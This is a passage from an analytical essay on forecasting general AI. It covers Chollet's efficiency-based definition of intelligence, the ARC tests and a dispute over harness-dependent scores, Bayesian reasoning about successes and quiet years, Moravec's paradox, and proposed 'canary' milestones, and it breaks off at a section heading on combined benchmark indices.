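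In "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet concludes that skill at a task cannot demonstrate intelligence in a machine, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. His argument shows that a machine can gain skill through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data, but not how much of a particular machine's skill came that way. AlphaGo could not have stored more than a tiny fraction of all Go positions, so it must have learned patterns that hold for positions outside its training. A forecaster could fairly take its win as evidence of some ability to generalise within Go.

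Chollet would call this local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee, such as making coffee in a kitchen the robot has never entered. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 only living things could do it. He thought deep learning was still limited to local generalisation and needed examples of almost everything it would face. He cites as evidence work on self-driving cars in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by plain supervised learning.

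### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what experience it had, and how much the tasks required it to generalise. His full formula averages over the possible courses of training. A simplified version is

$$I=\operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\,w\cdot\frac{S\times G}{P+E}\,\right].$$

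Here $w$ is the importance of the task and $S$ is the skill the system reaches. $G$ is the generalisation difficulty, which is zero if the simplest program that does perfectly in training is also good enough in the test, and close to 1 if the test requires something almost entirely different. $P$ is the relevant knowledge built into the system, and $E$ is the relevant new information it receives in training. $P$ and $E$ are both fractions of the information in the shortest program that can do the task.

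Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and reach the same skill, $S=0.8$. Let $w=1$ and $G=0.5$ for both. System A starts with little relevant knowledge ($P=0.1$) and needs little experience ($E=0.3$), while system B starts with a lot ($P=0.6$) and needs much more experience ($E=1.0$). Then

$$I_A=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.1+0.3}=1,\qquad I_B=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.6+1.0}=0.25.$$

A match between them would be even, but A is four times as intelligent by this measure. On a leaderboard for the game they would be tied, which would hide the difference that matters for predicting how they would do at the next game. (In the full theory, $G$ also depends on what the designers built in, so B's score would probably be lower still.)

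Experience in this formula includes only the practice that teaches a system something useful, not every game it plays. If two systems go through the same 100 lessons, the formula counts only ten for a system that has learned everything useful by then, but all 100 for one that is still learning at the end. Built-in knowledge unrelated to the task also hardly counts, so a language model that has read much of the internet still gets a good deal of credit if it learns a truly new task from three examples.

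No one can calculate the formula for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a critique in the form of a dialogue with a former student, explains that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can add a constant to every length, which seems harmless until one length is divided by another. In his example, $G$ is 1/100 in one language. In a second language, both lengths are greater by a million, and $G$ becomes

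$$\frac{1{,}000{,}001}{1{,}000{,}100}\approx 1.$$

The same task's generalisation difficulty has gone from almost zero to almost the maximum. Fixing one language would prevent this change, but no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error.

Gurevich still finds the informal idea attractive, and thinks that efficiency at acquiring skills is at least one sign of intelligence. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about it, Valiant was more doubtful and wanted to know which real-world phenomenon the model was meant to capture. Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a guide for research, not as the one true definition. It also helps forecasters by giving them specific questions to ask about a new result: what the designers built in, how much training the system needed, and how new the test was.

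Researchers disagree about whether competence in a narrow domain counts as intelligence. At the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said intelligence is knowing what to do when you don't know what to do, which is close to Chollet's view. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, was more willing to call a system intelligent for competence in a narrow domain. On his view, a Go program has some intelligence, but not necessarily any outside Go.

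Whether general AI has arrived can depend on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds if the definition counts only performance, but fails if it counts how efficiently a system acquires skills. He chose the definitions and scored them himself, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

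### General methods and general systems

The most common reply to the first-step fallacy is that the methods behind narrow successes also worked on many other tasks. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from 2021, argues that once researchers had programs that could beat people at chess-like games, they could apply the same techniques to many other problems that require searching through possible moves. The reviewer thinks this is how DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero so quickly.

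This reply can conflate two meanings of "general" that Brundage had distinguished. The first is a general approach for building narrow systems, where the same method can produce one system that plays Go and another that plays chess. The second is an approach for building general systems, where a single trained system plays both games and uses what it learned from one to improve at the other. MuZero was strong evidence of the first kind of generality. The second kind requires transfer learning, the use of knowledge from one task on another, and Brundage wrote in 2016 that transfer learning had not yet had its "Atari/AlphaGo moment".

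Brundage doubted that AlphaGo's methods were as general as DeepMind suggested, because the team's Go experts had shaped the design and training. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied DQN, its existing Atari program, to Go and got the same result. He proposed that forecasters rate the generality of finished systems separately from that of the methods used to build them.

Later work supports both sides. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind used a descendant of AlphaZero to find faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks rely on. So the method worked outside games, but it produced another narrow system.

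A stronger test is to see which techniques from the narrow systems of 2012–2019 are used in today's general-purpose models. Leading companies keep many details of their models secret, so the table describes what they and others have made public.

| Technique | Early narrow use | Place in general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Training large networks on GPUs | Labelling photographs (AlexNet, 2012) | Universal, on GPUs or similar chips |
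| Residual connections | Labelling photographs (ResNet, 2015) | In nearly all of them |
| Transformer | Translation (2017) | The usual basic design |
| Learning from human preferences | Atari games and simulated robots (2017) | Common in training chatbots |
| Proximal policy optimisation | Simulated robots (2017), then Dota 2 | Used in early chatbots; reasoning models use relatives of it |
| Tree search with a value network | Go (AlphaGo, 2016) | Rare |
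| Self-play from random moves | Chess, shogi and Go (AlphaZero, 2017) | Rare as a starting point |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Poker (Pluribus, 2019) | No known role |

Residual connections let each layer of a network add a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and output $x+F(x)$, instead of computing a new output from scratch. This made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers, and it works equally well for images and text. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, a method of learning from rewards in small steps, to train its Dota 2 bots and later to train language models to follow instructions.

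Most of the techniques that carried over to language models are ways of training large networks for any task. Those that did not are mostly the ones that made particular game programs superhuman. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had tried a tree search like AlphaGo's on a language model without success, partly because a text can continue in far more ways than a game. AlphaZero's best-known achievement was learning without human examples, but language models begin by imitating human writing, much as the original AlphaGo began by imitating human moves.

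Forecasters who concluded from AlphaGo in 2016 that large networks would succeed in many fields were therefore right, though any who expected general AI to look like a bigger AlphaGo were mostly wrong. Nobody knew beforehand which techniques would last. The transformer, which mattered more than any game program, was first presented as a way to improve translation scores, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

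### GPT-3 and the AI effect

Mitchell's inclusion of GPT-3 among the false first steps drew the sharpest objections. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. A user could put a few examples of a new task into the prompt, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern without further training. When OpenAI gave it invented words with definitions, it could also use them in sensible sentences.

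This was a different kind of evidence from a win at Go. The same trained system was doing many tasks, including some its developers had not prepared it for, which is roughly what Brundage had said was missing. To quantify the difference, the forum review guesses that chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, which would put GPT-3 closer to 100% than to chess in orders of magnitude. The review says the chess figure comes from a crude rule of thumb, and the GPT-3 figure is no better founded. The review also accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, because researchers tend to fit their methods to the task in front of them and then overestimate how much insight the result required.

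Some defenders of AI say that critics discount every success. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, critics said that it wasn't thinking. She called this the "AI effect". If critics always respond this way, the charge of a first-step fallacy cannot be refuted, because they will call any task narrow once a machine can do it.

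Chollet replies that the critics were right to change their minds. They had assumed that chess requires general intelligence because it does in people, and Deep Blue's 1997 victory showed that it doesn't in machines. The intelligence they had admired was that of the programmers. This is a fair defence of critics who learned from that result, but any critic could use it to justify dropping a standard once a machine has met it. Critics can avoid that charge by saying in advance what would count as evidence of general ability, as Chollet did by publishing a test.

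### The ARC tests

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape, or to continue a line until it hits an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square correct. The rule differs from task to task, and the tasks used for scoring are hidden, so nobody can look up the answers.

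ARC is designed to control for skill that comes from extra training or specialised knowledge. Its tasks rely only on knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early. Chollet lists four subjects this knowledge covers: objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers, and simple geometry. A test of vocabulary or chess, by contrast, would favour whoever had studied more.

The first results fitted his argument. GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few written examples, scored 0% on ARC in 2020. The winner of a public contest that year scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. But in December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

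By then the test had known weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, found that the 2020 contest entries had between them solved 49% of the hidden tasks, all by some form of brute-force search. Programs could therefore solve about half of the test without general ability, as Chollet had warned. In 2025 the foundation published ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids but has rules that are harder to find by trying combinations. Each of its tasks had been solved by at least two people within two attempts.

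ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A system has to find out what it controls, how the game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with them, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
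|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026) | About six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3.0% (best model, May 2025) | Above 90% (July 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.5% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under six months |

Anyone who took a low ARC score as a sign that general learning ability was decades away would have been wrong about each version of the test, and by a bigger margin each time. The scores don't show whether the systems that later did well had acquired that ability, because developers had a growing incentive to do well on the tests.

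### The dispute over harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published both the 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, and a second score of 99.9% for the same model with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes a model each observation, carries out its chosen actions and controls what it can still see of earlier events. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% comes from a harness that can use features designed by the model's developer, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context, the text it has available at any moment.

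OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score for comparing Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent. The technology site The Next Web argued that OpenAI's headline score came from the harness, not the model.

There are reasonable arguments for and against testing models with a common harness, meaning the same surrounding software. A common harness is the only way to find out which model is better, just as AlphaGo and its rivals needed equal hardware for a fair comparison. But customers use a model together with its software, and a harness that drops useful information may measure the model's memory more than its ability to learn. People also take notes during long tasks, which is not usually considered cheating.

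How to interpret the higher score depends on what kind of knowledge was built into OpenAI's tools, a distinction Chollet draws. If the tools summarise any long task in the same way, whether it is a game or an office job, they contain little knowledge about these games, and the score is a fair description of the whole system. If somebody had adjusted them to suit ARC-AGI-3, part of the skill would have come from that adjustment rather than from general ability. One way to find out would be to run the same setup, unchanged, on unfamiliar tasks of a different kind.

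The lower figure is better for measuring a trend because the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months reflects progress in models, while the rise to 99.9% also reflects a change of software. Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 30.2% in July, so the rise did not depend on a single company's model.

### Whether ARC became a narrow target

Chollet wrote in 2019 that the tasks in such a test should be unknown to both the system and its developers, and that nobody should use the test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Hardly any of the high scores meet these conditions. OpenAI included 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the training data for the high-scoring version of o3. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24%, according to Aguilera Briones. It came from a team at Nvidia, which had trained a small model on large numbers of artificial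 puzzles in the style of the test. The rules allowed this training, but it is a way to gain skill at the test from data rather than from general ability.

The best evidence that ARC became a narrow target is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 0.37% in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of grid puzzles. People who find the grid puzzles easy can also learn the games, because they use the same general capacity for both. Whatever Gemini used to solve the grids did not help it with the games, at least in the standard harness. Treating its ARC-AGI-1 score as a step toward general ability is therefore an example of the first-step fallacy, which Chollet had designed the test to avoid.

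There is also evidence on the other side. The models with the highest scores are general-purpose ones that also write software and prove theorems, so they are very unlike his table of stored responses. The scoring tasks are hidden, so a model still has to work out each rule for itself. And if ARC skill came only from practising one format, progress on the new format should have taken about as long as it did on the old one, but models made most of it in six months. They may have become better at learning unfamiliar things, or companies may have become faster at preparing for a well-known test, since the foundation publishes some of the games and developers can practise on similar ones.

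New models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 when those tests came out, before anyone had time to prepare for them. But the ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so the low first scores are largely a result of how it chose the tasks. They show that such tasks still exist, but not how well a model would do on a new task that nobody had picked for its difficulty.

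Designing a new version of ARC each time machines pass the old one looks like the AI effect. Chollet answered this in December 2024, when o3 had just done well on the first version. He wrote that general AI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives critics a fixed but demanding standard, since they could deny that a system is general because of a single remaining weakness. Forecasters can also watch how hard it is to find the next set of tasks, as well as the scores. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers had to give up puzzles on paper and build games.

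## How much a success or a failure should change a forecast

A low score on a new ARC test and a win at Go are both evidence about when general AI will arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives how much each result should change a forecast once the forecaster has estimated how likely that result was under each view of the future.

Take someone who gives a 10% chance to short timelines, meaning that general AI arrives within ten years. Two years then pass without a breakthrough. Suppose a quiet spell like this has a probability of 0.3 if timelines are short and 0.6 if they are long. The new probability of short timelines is

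$$\frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.6}=\frac{0.03}{0.57}\approx 0.05.$$

The numerator is the chance that timelines are short and two quiet years occur, and the denominator is the chance of two quiet years whether or not timelines are short.

The calculation is easier with odds. A 10% chance of short timelines is odds of 1 to 9. Two quiet years are half as likely if timelines are short as they are otherwise, so the odds halve to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Statisticians call this factor of one-half the likelihood ratio. If quiet years were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should stay at 10%.

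A breakthrough would have raised the 10% to about 16%, because its probability is 0.7 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones. The average of the 5% and the 16%, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is the original 10%. Anyone who forecasts a later arrival for general AI after every failure, but not an earlier one after a success, is therefore making an arithmetic error.

### The quiet years after AlphaGo

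In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), the researcher Tobias Baumann wrote that if general AI were less than ten years away, he would expect ground-breaking progress "all the time". Some people considered AlphaGo ground-breaking, but it had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Baumann had seen nothing comparable in the two and a half years since. He put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1–2%, against the 10% that others had suggested.

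For the quiet years alone to lower a forecast from 10% to 1–2%, they would have to be between five and eleven times as likely under long timelines as under short ones. That is possible if short timelines mean breakthroughs "all the time". Suppose breakthroughs come at random, once a year on average if timelines are short and once every five years if they are long. The chance of none in two and a half years is then $e^{-2.5}\approx 0.08$ under short timelines and $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$ under long ones, and 10% falls to 1.5%. But if short timelines mean a breakthrough only every two years, 10% falls to 5%. Nobody had data on how often breakthroughs come in the last decade before general AI.

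Baumann accepted that a period of little progress is weak evidence about when AI will transform society if progress could suddenly speed up shortly before then. He thought such a speed-up unlikely because technologies that attract heavy investment, such as cars and computer memory, have mostly improved smoothly, and because AI can't do much to speed up AI research until it is already very capable.

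He also answered people who say that we know too little to go below 10%. They would presumably have to give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system as well. With 20 such independent possibilities, the chance that at least one happens within ten years is $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$, and history hasn't been that eventful. This seems right as a warning against using 10% as a default, but it doesn't justify a forecast of 1%, which depends on the evidence about AI in particular.

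The weak point was the claim that nothing had happened. Google researchers had published the transformer in June 2017. OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October. Both were transformers trained on large amounts of ordinary text that then needed only a little extra training for each new task, such as answering questions about a passage. BERT set records on eleven language tasks.

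Whether GPT and BERT count as a breakthrough depends on the standard. Baumann's example of a breakthrough was advanced transfer between domains, such as playing many games well after training on only one. GPT and BERT transferred what they had learned, but only from language to language, and each task still required its own round of training. Using the numbers at the start of this section, a strict judge could say they fell short and lower the forecast from 10% to 5%, while a lenient judge would count them and raise it to 16%.

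In 2019, even people who were watching language models disagreed about them. Matthew, a commenter on the essay, called GPT-2 and the transformer a discontinuous jump. Another commenter, Brian, bet that a graph of language-model performance would look fairly continuous, and cited the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar's view that earlier models were nearly as good. Seven months later, Matthew had shifted to longer timelines and thought AI was probably at least 30 years away. One of his reasons, which Baumann had also given, was that if AI were close, it would be obvious. He seems to have written this only months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

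Baumann's ten years end in late 2028, so his forecast is still open. He prefers to define general AI as autonomous machines that contribute at least half of the world economy, and nothing close to that has happened. His argument used a looser definition, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, and the Cybernews poll showed that researchers disagree about whether one already exists. Some of his supporting claims have already failed. He doubted that growing interest could speed up the field by much, and he mentioned predictions that interest was about to decline, but investment grew enormously.

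The outcome at the end of 2028 may not show who was the better forecaster either. If general AI hasn't arrived by then, someone who gave it a 1.5% chance will have assigned 98.5% to that outcome, and someone who gave it a 10% chance will have assigned 90%. The ratio is 1.09, which is almost no evidence in favour of the first forecaster. If general AI has arrived, the ratio is nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the second.

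### Faster progress or an easier task

When AI succeeds at a task earlier than expected, either AI is progressing faster than people thought or the task was easier than they thought. Only the first explanation is a reason to expect other advances sooner.

In an example with made-up numbers, a forecaster in 2015 gives a 20% chance that progress is fast and, separately, a 30% chance that Go is easier for machines than it looks. Either could explain a program beating a champion by 2016. The table gives the forecaster's probabilities of such a win.

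| | Go is easy | Go is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 90% | 50% |
| Progress is slow | 60% | 5% |

When the program wins, both explanations become more likely. The chance that progress is fast rises from 20% to 42%, and the chance that Go was easy rises from 30% to 67%. If the forecaster then learns that Go was easy, the chance of fast progress drops back to 27%, because that fact already largely explains the win. It stays above 20% because even an easy task tends to be solved sooner when progress is fast.

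In the autumn of 2017, people argued about how much an AI success or failure should change a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had just published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which opens with an experiment from 1968. Psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky expected people to be just as slow to react to AI, because no event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to take it seriously.

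Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two gave tentative answers and the others gave none. He concluded that their belief that general AI was far off did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* that the question was excellent but the conclusion unfair. Nobody has such an answer ready, and a wrong one is embarrassing. Naming a task aloud may also make the answer wrong, since Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might set his staff to work on it. Mowshowitz's own answer, after some thought, was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. More importantly, a person can have a sensible view of the long run that predicts little about the next two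 years. For instance, someone may think that machine learning will succeed at many more tasks but never lead to general AI.

Mowshowitz argued that, on such a view, Go and two-player poker had turned out to be easier than expected. Forecasters should raise their expectations for similar problems, which are well-defined contests with positions that are simple to describe but can continue in a huge number of ways. They should change their dates for general AI only a little, if at all.

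One commenter objected that people can say "it was easier than we thought" about any success. Someone who never expects general AI sooner after an impressive result, or later after a disappointing one, is making no predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The made-up numbers suggest that each was partly right. Mowshowitz could reasonably revise his forecast only slightly if he had independent reasons to think Go was easy, such as its exact rules, which make practice games easy to generate. But this explanation becomes less plausible each time it is used. If five unrelated tasks fall early, and each had a 30% chance of being secretly easy, the chance that all five were is $0.3^5$, or about one in 400. Fast progress is then a more plausible explanation, unless something makes people misjudge a whole class of tasks in the same direction.

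### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is a good candidate for such a bias. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Mitchell treats ignoring this paradox as the second of her four fallacies.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the human brain has large, highly refined parts for both. Deliberate reasoning is recent and, in his account, a thin layer on top. People therefore find seeing effortless and algebra hard, although seeing may well take far more computation. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that we are least aware of what our minds do best. People judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it seems to take them,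 which is a poor guide to how hard the task will be for a machine.

DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that other games, such as charades, are much harder for machines. Children play charades at parties, but acting out a phrase without speaking takes acting skill, a command of language and a sense of how the other players will interpret each gesture. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that these abilities were far beyond any AI.

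The paradox now fits some tasks better than others. Mitchell's examples of things that people do without thought but that are hardest for machines were making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement. Machines can now make sense of most photographs, and chatbots routinely hold conversations. Walking among people, and physical work generally, still fits the paradox, as the slow progress on folding laundry suggests. Nobody seems to have staged a serious contest at charades. Current models can describe what a person in a video is doing, so guessing no longer looks far beyond them, but acting requires a body or at least a convincing animation of one.

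Mitchell also criticised a rule of thumb from the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. She thought the rule vastly underestimated unconscious perception. For labelling photographs and recognising speech, though, it has been rather more accurate than the paradox. People also arrived at the paradox from a skewed set of examples. Nobody is surprised when a task is easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both. People remember the mismatches, so the remembered examples can't show how common mismatches are.

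Richard Ngo, who considers Moravec's paradox important and underrated, pointed out that if chess and Go felt hard to people but turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics may be easy for machines too. Someone replied that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. That difference is real, but the Putnam result, which came decades ahead of the 2016 forecast, suggests that Ngo's point has held up well so far for mathematics. A sceptic who uses Moravec's paradox to play down a win at Go should therefore also expect early success at other things that people find intellectually hard, including some that matter much more than Go.

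### Problems that grow as people solve them

Steve Newman, a software engineer, noticed in 2023 that AI was passing one human test after another, yet he still thought general AI was decades away. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, he tries to reconcile the two by arguing that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them.

Self-driving cars are his main example of how solving one problem reveals others. Developers can't learn how a car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't cover enough miles to meet many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. By 2023 driverless cars had covered millions of miles, but their makers were still finding new difficulties. People had worked out that they could disable a car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and one car had driven into wet concrete. Cancer research followed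 the same pattern. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers came to see cancer as many diseases instead of one.

A team can make progress at the rate it predicted and still have to push back its forecast. Suppose a team believes that driving consists of 100 problems and solves ten a year, so it expects to finish in ten years. After five years it has solved 50 but has discovered 60 more. It now has 110 left, which is 11 years of work, a year more than it expected when it started.

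This is a problem for Hanson's question about how much of the distance a field has covered, because the answer can fall while the field advances. But by Bayes' rule, if hidden problems always turn up, a forecaster should allow for them from the beginning. A team that expected 100 hidden problems and found 60 should move its forecast date earlier. Newman therefore has good reason to say that people who extrapolate from current abilities tend to be too optimistic, but this doesn't justify pushing the date back every time somebody solves a part.

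He also thought that the tests machines were passing in 2023 amounted to one achievement repeated, because none needed background knowledge of a particular workplace and a qualified person could do each piece in a few minutes without revising anything. He compared this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't make anyone expect the player to win the Tour de France. His description of the tests was fair at the time but fits less well now. By the end of 2025, models were doing well on RE-Bench, whose machine learning problems human experts had worked on for eight hours each. Self-driving cars have also improved.

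### Canaries

If people can't agree afterwards whether GPT was a breakthrough or Go was easy, they could try to agree beforehand on which signs would count. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed this in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He called the signs canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* goes through his article line by line.

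Etzioni named four early signs of human-level AI, and the right-hand column of the table gives their status in late 2026. He excluded wins at games because people had done most of the work when they framed the problem and designed the solution. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it.

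| Etzioni's canary | Status |
|---|---|
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Partial at most |
| Self-driving cars at human level | Largely met, within limited areas |
| AI doctors | Parts of the job only |
| Substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's canaries, or warning signs, to appear. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered that it didn't know that one. To answer, a system has to work out that "it" means the trophy, and researchers had built a test, the Winograd schemas, from sentences like this. A commenter on the reply pointed out that GPT-2 had already raised the best score on the test from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could discuss the trophy and most other subjects.

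Driving came next. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, and its own studies found fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on comparable roads. It serves only areas it has prepared for, so a strict judge could deny that AI has mastered driving. But Waymo had spent more than fifteen years building a system for this one task. Etzioni refused to count Go because of the same kind of human framing, so success with this canary is weaker evidence about general ability than he expected.

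The other two canaries are harder to judge. In a study Google published in 2025, its medical chatbot did better than family doctors at diagnosing actors who played patients over text chat. But Etzioni's AI doctor must also consult colleagues and handle unanticipated cases across the whole job, and a text chat tests little of that. His example for the first canary was a teenager who decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking is the weak spot and practises it. Models can now plan and run machine learning experiments, but on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, people choose the problem and the score for them.

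A warning sign of general AI is useful only if it appears neither too late nor too early. One that appears a year before general AI leaves no time to prepare, and one that appears fifty years before should hardly change a ten-year forecast. Etzioni claimed that after one of his "canaries", or warning milestones, was reached, there would still be "ample time" to design off-switches and draw red lines. His critic agreed that most of the canaries would be good evidence that human-level AI is close, but thought the claim made no sense because stronger evidence would mean less time remained. The critic compared the plan to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic has started. Six years later, one milestone has been reached and another nearly has, and researchers still disagree about how close general AI is. This doesn't show that Etzioni was right about having ample time, because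 nobody knows how much time is left.

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding them. The first step is to ask experts which abilities current systems lack, and to treat each one as a milestone. Machine learning researchers should describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists should describe what they see missing in machines, so that nobody has to guess outside their own field. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The last step is to choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that everything later has to pass through.

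If two experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, a map, unlike a survey of dates, can show which arrow they disagree about, and so what evidence would change their minds.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, using Cremer's interviews with 25 experts for the first step. They drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and call the result far from definitive. It gave three candidates. The first is the ability to build abstract representations whose parts can vary separately, as a sentence keeps its structure when the names in it change. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory depend on this ability. The second is flexible memory, with arrows to continual learning and to revising old interpretations when new information comes in. The third is the ability to posit things that nobody can see directly,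 such as another person's intentions.

It is hard to tell whether any of these has appeared. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematics problems, which the map places after the first canary. Either the networks have acquired the underlying ability, or the arrows were wrong and grammar never required it. Models also answer many written questions about people's intentions correctly, but researchers dispute whether they do so by representing intentions or by some shortcut. Etzioni's canaries are tasks, so an observer can see whether a machine does them, even if it uses a narrow method. An ability inside a network is closer to what forecasters want to know about, but there is no agreed test for it.

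Flexible memory is the clearest of the three, and it is still mostly missing. A typical model can consult saved notes and a long record of the current task, but its weights stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee does. On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, a system that did keep learning would make several other abilities possible at once. They warn that the later milestones might then follow very quickly, and suggest that future maps estimate the time between one milestone and the next.

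## Measures that combine many tasks

A forecaster who watches for a single ability may pick the wrong one. Since 2017, several organisations have tried to avoid this mistake by collecting results on many tasks and, more recently, by combining them into a single score for each model.

### From tables of results to a single score

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions. It gathered results from blog posts, review articles, specialist websites and research papers for tables it launched in 2017. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Eckersley and Nasser, organises these results into problems, metrics and measurements. For example, image classification is a problem, the ImageNet test is a metric for it, and ResNet's error rate is a measurement. The tables had 58 problems,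 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements, and they listed 62 of the metrics as solved.

Nearly half of the metrics were solved, but 46 of the 62 solved were for Atari games, which each had their own. Without the video games, 16 of 76 metrics were solved. Another 34 problems, including learning an important fact from a single example, had no metric. One metric required a single system that could solve every other solved problem in the document, and nobody had marked it as solved. EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017) says the tables have not changed since that year.

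The AI Index, a yearly report that also began in 2017, at first measured activity more than ability. Its measures included research papers, course enrolment, start-ups, job openings and media mentions (Stanford University, 2017). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (AI Index, 2019) has a timeline of tasks on which machines had matched people, but warns that these achievements don't show whether the systems could generalise to other tasks. It also raises the questions of how to weight the parts of a combined test and how to measure tasks on which AI is making no progress.

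By then some benchmarks were already combining tasks. GLUE, released in May 2018, gave one system nine language tests and averaged the results. In June 2019, systems passed its human baseline, which came from non-experts. Its makers had just released a harder version, SuperGLUE, and within five months Google's T5 model scored 88.9 on it, compared with 89.8 for people. An average of nine tests can therefore saturate as quickly as a single test. To follow progress for longer, a forecaster needs a way to join old benchmarks to new ones.

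### The Epoch Capabilities Index

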